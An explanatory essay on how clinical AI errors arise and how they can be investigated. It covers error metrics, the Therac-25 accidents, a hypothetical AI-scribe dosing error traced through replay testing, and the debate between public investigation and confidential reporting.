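# Medical AI errors: public investigation, explainable decisions and the power to intervene

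## How clinical AI makes errors and how they reach patients

Clinical AI is software that uses a model learned from patterns in past data, rather than rules written by a programmer, to produce an output that someone uses in a patient's care. Some outputs are wrong, and whether a wrong output harms anyone depends on who sees it, what they do about it and whether anyone notices the mistake in time.

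Three kinds of system illustrate most of the difficulties. An image reader flags mammograms or other scans that may show cancer. A risk score uses a hospital patient's pulse, blood results and other records to estimate the chance that the patient is about to deteriorate, and triggers an alert when that chance is high enough. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, drafts a note from a recorded consultation or gives advice in response to a medical question.

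The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized for sale. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 of them in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from an advisory firm, gives the same total and dates it to the FDA's update of 4 September. It reports 42 authorizations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone.

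These figures count products, not uses, and they are incomplete. The FDA compiles the list by searching public authorization summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. Much clinical software is also not legally a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) says Congress has excluded administrative software, electronic patient records, and decision support that meets certain criteria, including that a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that reads images for cancer needs FDA authorization, but a note-drafting tool may well not, and a risk score may or may not need it.

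Very few FDA-authorized devices run on a language model, but there seems to be at least one, an insulin-management app called UpDoc. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traced its clearance to 23 December 2025 in the FDA's own database. Mesko writes that the FDA had authorized no such device, and the Congressional Research Service had found none in early June 2026. The company announced UpDoc only on 25 June. The app's design is cautious. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm works out the dose.

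### What the accuracy figures mean

An image reader or a risk score usually computes a number, then converts it to a yes or no. Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the number at which the software raises an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

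Suppose 1,000 people are screened for cancer, 1% of them have it, and the image reader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alert | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The reader finds nine of the ten cancers and misses one. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy people, which makes 99 false alerts. Only 9 of the 108 alerts are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. The software is working as specified, but healthy people so outnumber sick ones that flagging even a small share of them produces most of the alerts. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, the same reader would give 90 true alerts and 90 false ones per thousand patients, a positive predictive value of 50%.

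Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that never raised an alert would miss every cancer but still be right for 990 people in 1,000, compared with 900 for the reader in the table.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If a higher threshold raises specificity to 95% and lowers sensitivity to 80%, false alerts fall from 99 to about 50 and missed cancers rise from one to two. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall, which is a clinical judgement and partly a budgetary one. A risk score should also be checked for calibration, which means that about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk should deteriorate.

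Drafted notes and advice do not fit into such a table, because the possible inputs are unlimited and many answers are acceptable. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA paper of August 2026 on this problem. Because nobody can test every possible input, the agency is considering whether to assess generative AI devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess clinicians, first testing their knowledge and safe behaviour, then gathering evidence from real or realistic practice.

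By the same arithmetic, a single missed cancer does not prove a malfunction. A reader with 90% sensitivity misses an average of one cancer in ten even when it is working properly. Out of 20 cancers, it would be expected to miss two, and chance alone would produce three or more misses about a third of the time. Six or more would occur by chance only about once in a hundred, so a hospital that finds that many should suspect a fault. Both figures assume that the misses are independent. A single miss may still have a specific cause, such as a corrupted image or a bad update, and an inquiry may find it. To turn a count of errors into a rate, investigators need the exposure denominator, which is the number of times the hospital used the system. For missed cancers, they also need to know how many of those patients had the disease.

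### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a wrong output, such as when an image reader misses a visible tumour or a language model records an allergy in the notes of a patient who has none. According to Mondaq's report on an FDA discussion paper, language models can make false statements that look entirely credible, and can give varying outputs to similar inputs. An investigator who enters the same question again may therefore not reproduce the error.

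People can also misuse a correct output. In the opinion article *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) warn of "scope creep", in which clinicians use a tool for diagnosis when regulators approved it only for screening or triage. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees the device, while the Care Quality Commission and other health regulators oversee its use, so this mistake falls on the boundary between their responsibilities. Clinicians may also defer to an output when they should have overruled it (automation bias), or they may not act at all. Habli and colleagues point out that hospitals already have non-AI systems that identify many deteriorating patients, but staff do not always escalate treatment as a result. A more accurate risk score does not help if the delay is in the ward's response.

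Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A clinician can read a false statement in a draft note before she signs it, but if the draft leaves out chest pain that the patient mentioned in passing, she has to remember the consultation to notice the gap. A cancer that the image reader fails to flag is hard to catch for the same reason, especially in a clinic that uses the reader to decide which scans get a second look.

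An output that is sound in general can be wrong for its context. Good average performance can hide poor results for patients with several illnesses or from groups with few examples in the training data. Habli and colleagues give the example of software that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls but fails on some accents. The system may also lack relevant information. A risk score uses the electronic record, for example, while a nurse at the bedside can see that the patient looks very ill.

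Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because patients, equipment, practice or software have changed. A new scanner or a new mix of patients can cause it even if the model stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites two examples. Kolla and colleagues (2025) studied a risk model in use across the US Veterans Health Administration and found that its positive predictive value fell and its false positives rose over the years. Xu and colleagues (2025) found uneven drift in a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and showed that updating the model could improve its performance. A hospital relying on a validation study from 2023 therefore has to check how well the results still apply.

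### One version in many hospitals

Radiologists do not all make the same mistakes, but a hundred hospitals that run the same version of an AI image reader share its weaknesses. If that version mishandles scans from a certain model of scanner, it will do so at every one of those hospitals that uses the scanner.

Such a fault can be almost invisible at a single hospital. If an update lowers the reader's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital that screens 1,000 people at 1% prevalence will miss two cancers instead of one, and no one there could tell this from bad luck. Across a hundred such hospitals, the update causes a hundred more missed cancers. Only someone who pools the cases and knows which version each hospital was running can see the pattern. The version matters because products change under the same name. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found that 44.9%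 of the FDA-approved radiology AI devices they examined had gone through software-version updates. Many language-model products also run on a general-purpose model from another company, and the device maker may know little about that model's training data. A fault in the underlying model could therefore appear in products sold under several brand names.

This uniformity also makes errors faster to correct, because one corrected version can fix the problem at every site that installs it, whereas changing a habit in several hundred radiologists takes time.

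### From a flaw to an injury

Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe the path from a flaw to an injury in five stages, and for each stage they identify a point where someone can stop the flaw from causing harm.

An error begins with an *upstream vulnerability*, a defect in the data, the design or the quantity that the model predicts. The best-known example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who examined an algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for medical need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Testing its accuracy against spending data would not have revealed this, since the model could predict spending well. Before launch and after any material change, developers and clinicians have to ask whether the target and the data represent what they are supposed to. If not, they should hold the system back.

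In the second stage, the defect shows up in *AI behaviour* as a misclassification, an omission or unwarranted confidence. A hospital can catch it by testing the system on its own patients, first in a silent trial where the software runs but clinicians do not see its results. Developers can also make the software abstain when an input lies outside the conditions under which they validated it.

The third stage is *human-workflow mediation*, in which someone accepts, questions, checks, postpones or ignores the output. A hospital can find out beforehand how clinicians are likely to respond by giving them deliberately wrong advice in a test and counting how many follow it. It also has to decide who verifies the output and give that person time to do it.

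The *decision or system effect* comes next. This is the change in testing, treatment, referral or staff time. In the screening example, the 108 alerts become 108 appointments. If the clinic has room for only 60, a queue forms, and the nine patients with cancer wait alongside the 99 without it. This can cause harm even if every output meets the specification. The remedies are organisational: a different threshold, more capacity, or a narrower group of patients.

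The last stage is *downstream harm*, in which Sebin and Karaman Sebin include injury, delay, unequal access, breaches of privacy, and burdens on staff heavy enough to degrade care. It is then too late to protect the patient already affected, but the hospital and the developer can still protect later patients if they report the event, correct the fault, and either return to an earlier version known to work (rollback) or withdraw the system.

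Real events may skip stages of the scheme or loop back, as the two researchers acknowledge. They chose their literature by judgement, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively. The scheme is best used for asking where a given error got through.

Two studies from Kenya, both by Agweyu and colleagues (2026), show why the stages need separate counts. In the first, reviewers examined 1,469 encounters at 16 primary-care clinics where clinicians had advice from a language model. They judged the advice actively harmful in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those 115 recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In about 118 other cases, an existing risk was fully mitigated, though the paper counts encounters and some may overlap.

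That is 8.0% of all encounters, about the same share as received harmful advice. The second study, a randomized trial of 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the system. So a rate of harmful output that sounds alarming coincided with no measurable harm to patients. However, 14 days is a short follow-up, and a trial of this size could miss rare injuries.

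Hardly any clinical AI products have evidence about patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. It found a registered prospective trial for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three.

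### Openness, reasons and control

Debates about clinical AI errors often confuse three properties that a system can have separately. Transparency is openness about what the system is, how its developers tested it and when clinicians use it. Explainability is how well a person can learn, in terms they can use, why the system gave a particular output. Manageability is people's ability to limit, correct, override, suspend or withdraw the system. Laws and papers often call this human oversight.

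A company may publish every test of its image reader without being able to explain why the reader flagged one scan and passed another, but the hospital can still switch it off. A risk score that adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure is easy to explain, but its vendor may keep the test results secret, and ward staff may be unable to silence its alerts.

Suppose the image reader misses a cancer and the patient learns of it a year later. Some people want a public investigation so that other hospitals and patients can learn what went wrong, while others expect staff and companies to report more, and more frankly, if the reports stay confidential. People also disagree about whether the patient and her doctor are entitled to an explanation of the output, or whether rigorous evidence of the image reader's performance would protect patients better. A third disagreement is about whether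 a supervising clinician could realistically have caught the miss, or whether safety has to come from limits, monitoring and a means of shutdown that developers and hospitals build in beforehand.

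## The case for investigating AI errors in public

Hospitals that run the same version of an AI system share its faults, so if one hospital publishes a fault it finds, the others can act before it injures their own patients.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. One programmer had written the software over several years. The accidents are a good guide to how news of a fault travels between hospitals, but they show little about how AI models go wrong, because the software contained no learned model and an engineer could in principle read every line. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs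 the events from sources that included lawsuits and regulators' files.

The first patient told the technician in Marietta, Georgia, that the machine had burned her. He replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The physicist called the manufacturer, AECL, to ask whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not.

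Seven weeks after that accident, the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a second patient. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a faulty switch, modified the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When it wrote to American users, it asked them to check the position of one component but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause, then X-rayed the heating pad she slept on to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later explained that they had not believed an overdose was possible because the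 claimed improvement in safety was so large.

The next two overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas. After the first, on 21 March 1986, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, says he asked them about other overexposures and they told him they knew of none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed another man. He died within three weeks, and the first Tyler patient died five months after his accident.

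Hager then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they found that the fault depended on typing speed. She had entered X-ray mode by mistake and corrected it to electron mode. If she completed the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the screen showed the new mode but the software kept the beam settings for X-rays, which require a far stronger beam. The next day, an AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type faster.

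Owners of an older machine, the Therac-20, heard about Tyler informally. One of them, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had a machine that blew its fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced this to the same bug. The Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off, so nobody had been hurt. Borger told the FDA, which told the other owners.

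Nobody understood the software fault in 1985, so a public report on the first two accidents could only have described two severe burns and a manufacturer unsure of the cause. Even that would have given the staff at Yakima a reason to suspect the machine instead of the heating pad. AECL could have done the same with a frank private letter to the hospitals that owned a Therac-25, but the letter would not have reached owners of the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the two machines shared software. Publication would also have let outsiders examine the switch theory, which Leveson and Turner think was probably wrong.

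Knowing about a fault is of limited use if nobody has to correct it. In January 1987 the Therac-25 at Yakima overdosed a second patient, delivering an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. By then the FDA had declared the machine defective, and its users had formed a group and met to discuss the accidents. An AECL manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this overdose, but the changes were still not in place nine months after those accidents.

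*The London Protocol* (Vincent and Adams, 2006) contrasts healthcare with aviation, which investigates its accidents exhaustively, circulates the lessons widely, and has regulators who make important changes mandatory. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, nobody ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and much about how AECL developed and tested the software remains unknown.

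### Examining more than the software

Leveson and Turner argue that the accidents had more than one cause, and the second Yakima overdose supports them because it came from a different bug from the one at Tyler. They list several contributing factors: AECL had no procedure for following up every report of an accident, its engineers removed hardware protections because they trusted the software, their programming practices were probably inadequate, and they relied on unrealistic estimates of risk. An inquiry that stopped at the eight-second fault at Tyler would have left these other problems uncorrected.

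Carl Macrae applies this reasoning to clinical AI. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) summarises his argument that investigators cannot explain how AI contributed to an injury by examining the technology alone. They also have to study the people, equipment and organisation around it, and combine technical evidence with clinical records, management decisions and the experience of patients and staff. In his view, they should treat clinicians and AI as a single "distributed cognitive system", in which each does part of the thinking behind a decision.

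Macrae (2026), in *Systemic AI Safety*, poses questions that a health service should be able to answer before an accident. How will anyone notice that AI has contributed to harm? Who holds the data, and on what terms will they share it? Who has the expertise to analyse it, and who will make sure that improvements happen? The questions about data are difficult in practice because the supplier may hold the software's logs while the hospital holds the patient's records.

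A broad inquiry can find so many contributing causes that the supplier of a defective product avoids blame. The Therac-25 did have bugs, and someone had to find and remove them. A sound investigation therefore includes a narrow technical test as well as an account of the wider circumstances.

Healthcare already has a method for investigating the wider causes of an error. The London Protocol, a procedure for analysing clinical incidents, was first published in 2004 and revised by Vincent, Adams and colleagues (2024) in *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*. They use one patient's journey as a "window on the system", looking for weaknesses that could hurt other patients. They avoid the term root-cause analysis because it implies one cause, or only a few. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* calls this assumption "root cause seduction" and adds that many analyses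 stop at human error without looking for what caused it.

The revised protocol keeps the analysis separate from any disciplinary procedure. It also gives patients and families a larger part in the review, and has reviewers study what went well, including how staff recovered from a mistake. Vincent and his co-authors write that the quality of incident analysis varies and is often poor, and that organisations under pressure to deliver many reports produce repetitive ones with recommendations that nobody can carry out. Publishing every shallow report would not do much for safety. The researchers would prefer fewer and deeper investigations, and they caution against basing recommendations on a single incident.

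Johnston and colleagues propose to adapt this protocol to AI. Investigators would still follow the patient's journey through care, reconstructing how the clinicians, the AI system and their surroundings performed together. Johnston and colleagues argue that this does not require access to every internal computation. Investigators don't normally have complete access to a doctor's thoughts either, and reconstruct her decisions from records and interviews. They do need enough evidence to explain the event, which may require new duties to log what AI systems do, keep the logs and let investigators see them. The proposal is a short letter to a journal, and nobody has yet shown how well it works.

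### From a wrong dose to a published finding

In a hypothetical case, a rheumatologist tells a 74-year-old woman with diabetes to take 15 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, each day. The hospital's AI scribe, which drafts letters from recorded consultations, writes 50 mg in the letter to her general practitioner (GP). The rheumatologist signs the letter, and the GP prescribes 50 mg. Doctors use that dose for other conditions, so it does not look absurd. Twelve days later, the patient is in an emergency department with dangerously high blood sugar.

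An investigator begins by preserving whatever an update or routine deletion would destroy. For the scribe, this means the recording, the transcript, the draft, the signed letter and the history of edits between them. The investigator also records the product and language model versions, saves the settings (including those for the letter template and microphone) and keeps a copy of the screen as the doctor saw it. In this case, the supplier deletes recordings after 14 days, so the hospital has two days left.

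The Therac-25 hospitals lost evidence of this kind. At Marietta, the function that printed a record of each treatment was switched off. By the time the Yakima staff decided the burn was abnormal, they had thrown away the slotted trays that might have explained its stripes. Leveson and Turner recommend that designers build audit trails into software from the start. For AI products, the version number needs particular care because existing records only partly link software updates to safety events, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin.

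Reviewers next assemble the patient's timeline, which the London Protocol has them do from documents, interviews and observation of the place where care happened. The woman is an essential witness. She remembers the doctor saying "fifteen", and she asked her pharmacist why she had ten tablets a day when she had expected three. The pharmacist checked the prescription, which matched the GP's record, which in turn matched the letter. Once the rheumatologist had signed, every later check missed the error because it compared records that all contained the same wrong dose.

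The investigator then establishes what each person saw and did. The log shows that the rheumatologist opened the draft at 1.05 p.m., at the end of his clinic, with six others waiting. He had it on his screen for 40 seconds and corrected the spelling of a name. The dose was in the third paragraph, in ordinary type, with no link to the recording. The GP could not tell from the finished letter that software had drafted it. It would be accurate to say that the doctor failed to check the letter, but that would explain very little about how the error happened.

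For the technical test, the investigator replays the same recording on the same version with the same settings. The scribe may not repeat its error every time, so one replay is not enough. If an error occurs in 3% of runs, 20 independent replays have a 54% chance of missing it. The investigator runs the recording 100 times and gets 50 mg in 22 of them. In those 22 runs the transcript already contains "fifty", so the fault lies in the speech recognition and not in the part that composes the letter.

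She varies the input one feature at a time. When the rheumatologist repeats his sentence facing the microphone, the error appears once in 100 runs. When he says "fifteen, one five", it does not appear at all. Changing the drug makes no difference, but "sixteen" becomes "sixty". In the original recording, he had turned towards his computer while speaking, and the end of the word was faint. The same procedure succeeded at Tyler, where AECL's engineers had tested the machine without varying the typing speed.

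None of these tests requires the supplier's code. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) say that auditors rarely get access to a model's code and internal parameters because companies regard them as intellectual property. They argue that most of the benefit of access comes from being able to submit new cases to the model and see its outputs. This supports Johnston and colleagues, but replays can establish when an error occurs without showing why the model makes it, and the supplier may need to examine the model's internals to fix it. The hospital also needs the old version of the model to remain available. It should secure this in the contract, because a supplier facing a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer the old version.

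### Searching for other patients

A fault that injured one patient has probably affected others. Liu and colleagues describe a way to find them, called the medical algorithmic audit. Auditors define what the system is for, map how it might fail and what would follow, and collect the model's documentation, data and earlier test results. They rank the possible failures by severity and frequency, and sometimes by how hard they are to detect, to decide what to examine first. They then test the system and decide what to change. Hospitals can use the audit before or after an accident.

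In testing, auditors search the known errors for something they have in common. They compare performance across groups, such as patients of different ages or scans from different machines. They also try to provoke failures by altering inputs, much as the investigator altered the recording.

Liu and colleagues describe an audit of software that detects hip fractures. The software's overall error rate was 2.5%. When the auditors read through the mistakes, they noticed many abnormal bones and joints, so they labelled all such cases in the data. The software was wrong in half of them.

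In another example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had learned to recognise the drains that doctors insert to treat them. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Patients without drains are the ones whose collapsed lung a doctor may not have found yet. An investigator who looked at a single missed case would have had no reason to suspect the drains.

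At the hypothetical hospital, the investigator checks 4,000 recent letters that contain a dose such as 13, 15, 30 or 50 mg against the prescribing system and any surviving recordings and drafts. She finds nine wrong doses. Doctors corrected five before signing, but the other four, including this patient's, were sent with the error. Seven of the nine were in the 600 letters recorded on laptop microphones, a rate of about 1.2%, compared with two in the 3,400 recorded on desk microphones, or 0.06%.

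Nine errors are too few to confirm a pattern. Liu and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups produce false alarms, because they involve small numbers and many tests, and that auditors should confirm any pattern in a larger sample. Other hospitals that use the same scribe can supply that sample, but only if they know what to look for. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to report near misses, such as the five drafts corrected here because the doctor noticed the errors, since another site may not have the same safeguard.

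The investigator can now list contributing factors. *From Blame to Learning*, a summary of the revised London Protocol, gives eight levels at which to look for them: the patient, the individual staff member, the task, the team, the working environment, information systems and technology, the organisation, and the wider institutional context. In this case the patient had no written note of her dose, and the rheumatologist reviewed his letters in a batch at the end of a long clinic. The clinic and the GP's practice had no agreed way to confirm a new drug. The room had a poor microphone, and the scribe did not highlight doses. The hospital had shortened its appointments because it expected the scribe to save time. If the product was not legally a medical device, no regulator had examined it as one before the hospital bought it.

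### Correcting, retesting and publishing

The hospital cannot wait for a perfect remedy, so it tells doctors at once to type every dose themselves and replaces the laptop microphones. Liu and colleagues distinguish between what users can do, such as adding checks, limiting the use of a system or withdrawing it, and what developers can do, such as retraining the model. The supplier issues a new version that highlights each dose and, when the doctor selects one, plays the matching part of the recording.

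Then the investigator repeats the tests. AECL claimed that its first modification, a new switch design, was an improvement, but it had never reproduced the fault at Hamilton and so could not show that the fault was gone. When AECL later proposed changes to the software, the FDA insisted on rigorous testing after every modification, in case a correction broke something else. For the scribe, this means replaying the original recording and several hundred others in which the doctor did say "fifty", since the corrected model might now write "fifteen" instead and cause dangerous underdoses. A hundred replays without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%, so the hospital also has to keep checking a sample of real letters.

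It then publishes its findings, within the limits of legal privilege and patient confidentiality. The report leaves out the names of the patient and the staff but has to identify the product precisely so that readers can tell whether they own it.

| Field in the public report | Entry in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| Product and versions | Name of the scribe, release number, underlying language model, dates in use |
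| Intended and actual use | Drafting letters for a doctor to check; actual use matched intended use |
| Input and settings | Doctor facing away from a laptop microphone; standard letter template |
| Output and correct output | 50 mg daily; 15 mg daily |
| What staff saw and did | Dose in plain type; 40-second review; GP and pharmacist relied on the letter |
| Effect on the patient | Twelve days at the wrong dose; emergency treatment for high blood sugar |
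| Replay results | 22 errors in 100 runs; 1 in 100 with the doctor facing the microphone |
| Similar cases and exposure denominator | 9 wrong doses in 4,000 relevant letters, 5 of them near misses |
| Conditions of higher risk | Laptop microphones: 7 in 600 letters, compared with 2 in 3,400 |
| Contributing factors | Batch review, short appointments, no confirmation of new drugs |
| Action and retest | Typed doses, new microphones, new version; results of each test |
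| Still unknown | Whether accents matter; error rates at other hospitals |

The row on similar cases lets another hospital judge how urgent the matter is. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that existing public reports seldom allow this because they lack exposure denominators (the total number of uses or patients) and rarely separate the AI from the equipment and people around it. The last row prevents a repeat of what happened after Hamilton, when AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause, but the hospitals had heard mainly about the improvement in safety.

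### England's investigation of AI scribes

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients across England, opened an investigation on 6 August 2026 into ambient voice technology, which includes AI scribes like the one in the example. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives HSSIB's reasons, none of which is a particular injury. National organisations and others had told HSSIB of possible dangers. It found that hospitals were adopting the technology at a growing pace while its safety implications were not fully understood, and that published work and official programmes had concentrated on efficiency. It also saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone would notice new risks.

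The investigation covers hospital care for adults with acute illness. HSSIB wants to know how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, what risks they carry, and how people understand accountability for their safety within hospitals and nationally. It will use an analysis framework designed for AI systems in general, and it has invited patients, families and staff to contribute. It expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

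A finding from a national investigation could affect many providers. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reports that the health service in the Midlands has bought one supplier's scribe for all 1,239 of its GP practices and 15 hospital and community trusts. It also quotes guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not currently medical devices. A public investigation may therefore be the closest independent scrutiny that some of these products receive.

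The arrangement has two weaknesses. It excludes GP practices, although the Midlands purchase alone covers more than a thousand of them. And by summer 2027 many suppliers will probably have replaced the versions that hospitals were using when the work began. Findings about staffing, checking and accountability should still apply after that, but a fault like confusing "fifteen" with "fifty" needs a warning within days. An investigator could publish a short notice as soon as replay confirms an error, and the full account later.

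### Does hindsight make the error look obvious?

To a reader who knows that the patient was harmed, the 50 mg in the letter stands out, the doctor seems careless, and the obvious recommendation is that doctors should take more care. If investigations reliably produce this illusion, publishing them could humiliate people who did nothing unusual and teach other hospitals very little.

The operator at Tyler would be easy to blame. Her machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", and she pressed the key to continue while her patient was getting up from the table to find help. But continuing was the normal thing to do with the information she had. The machine stopped often, and the only consequence had been inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions of one type on some days. The operator's manual did not explain the codes, the display indicated that the patient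 had received too little radiation, and her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. That day the video monitor was also unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Johnston and colleagues ask investigators to reconstruct performance "within the circumstances at the time", which is why the screen, the log and the settings matter. An investigator can also test whether the error was as easy to catch as it looks in hindsight. She mixes the uncorrected letter with six accurate ones and gives the batch to 20 other rheumatologists, with the same nine minutes to review it and no account of what happened. If 16 of the 20 sign the uncorrected letter, asking doctors to take more care is unlikely to protect the next patient, but if only two sign it, the hospital should ask what was different about that afternoon.

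Such a test does not remove the bias completely. The doctors know they are taking part in a test, and the investigator chose this letter because the outcome was bad. Including near misses helps, because it shows how often the same working conditions produced no injury. A confidential inquiry has the same problem, but fewer outsiders can notice it.

Publication may change how freely people talk. Hager could reproduce the Tyler fault because the operator told him exactly what she had typed, including her mistake.

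## The case for confidential reporting, and what the law requires

If the operator at Tyler had expected her account to reach a court or a disciplinary panel, she might have said as little as possible, and Hager might never have reproduced the fault.

The case for confidential reporting rests on evidence that investigators can get only from people with something to lose by giving it. In the hypothetical case of the AI scribe, the log records that the rheumatologist had the draft on his screen for 40 seconds. No log would record that he stopped reading past the second paragraph months ago because the letters were always right, or that his colleagues do the same. That habit may endanger more patients than the laptop microphone does. Near misses are even easier to hide, because when a doctor corrects a wrong dose before signing, the hospital usually learns of it only if she mentions it.

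Until 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who admitted letting two aircraft get too close risked a penalty and exposure in the press. Parliament then made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic service, later wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The same law made it an offence not to report, so confidentiality alone cannot explain the increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, most of those events would probably have gone unreported under the old rules.

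Fear is only one reason healthcare staff underreport errors. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), asked the public, clinicians and companies for evidence on AI and received 761 responses. According to its summary (MHRA, 2026), healthcare professionals were concerned that staff underreport safety incidents in general, with workload a significant reason. Legal protection would not reduce that workload. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, puts more weight on fear, and told the regulator that "fragmented liability fosters a pervasive fear environment". techUK's members would also benefit from clearer limits on their liability.

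The second argument is patients' privacy. A report of the steroid overdose that gave the patient's age, her diabetes, the hospital and the month might be enough for her neighbours to recognise her. If the hospital removes her age, illness and the date, other hospitals learn less. AI errors can be harder to anonymise because the most useful evidence is often the input itself. The scribe's recording contains the patient's voice, and a head scan contains her face. Schwarz and colleagues (2019) gave face-recognition software photographs of 84 volunteers and unnamed MRI scans of their heads, and the software correctly matched 70 of the volunteers to their scans.

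Companies also have reasons to want confidentiality. To explain an error fully, a supplier may have to reveal where its training data came from, how it set its thresholds and what its unpublished tests found. If an investigator publishes everything, the supplier will hand over only what the law compels. Publication can also hurt a company that urges its customers to report every problem. It will receive more reports than a rival that discourages them, and without figures for how much each product is used, readers may conclude that its product is more dangerous.

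### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

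The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline them, took over handling the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still operates.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more detail. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name, remove other identifying details, and put the account in a database that anyone can search. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the people who can fix it.

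FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and the FAA has not found another against him in the previous five years.

NASA publishes the reports it receives through the Aviation Safety Reporting System and conceals only who wrote them, although people sometimes cite the system as proof that safety depends on secrecy. Accidents are investigated separately by the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its conclusions about the cause. A federal statute keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

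### Privilege for American hospitals

American healthcare has its own legal protection for reports, although it does much less to spread the lessons. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a privilege, meaning a right to withhold information from a court, for reports that hospitals and other providers voluntarily make to a patient safety organization. These organizations, which the federal health department lists, collect and analyse reports from many providers.

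When a hospital prepares an account of an error to send to such an organization, the account becomes "patient safety work product", as does the organization's own analysis. A patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain either or use it in a civil case, and a licensing board cannot use either to discipline the doctor. A criminal court can use them, but only after a judge has examined the material in private and found that it contains evidence of a crime, is important to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids providers from punishing employees who report in good faith.

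The privilege does not cover medical records, other original records, or information that the hospital keeps for a separate purpose. If the scribe error had happened in the United States, the patient's lawyer could probably still obtain the draft, the signed letter and the edit history. The privilege would cover the rheumatologist's written admission to the patient safety organization that he had stopped reading his letters closely, but not the fact itself. If the lawyer asked him under oath whether he had stopped, he would have to answer truthfully.

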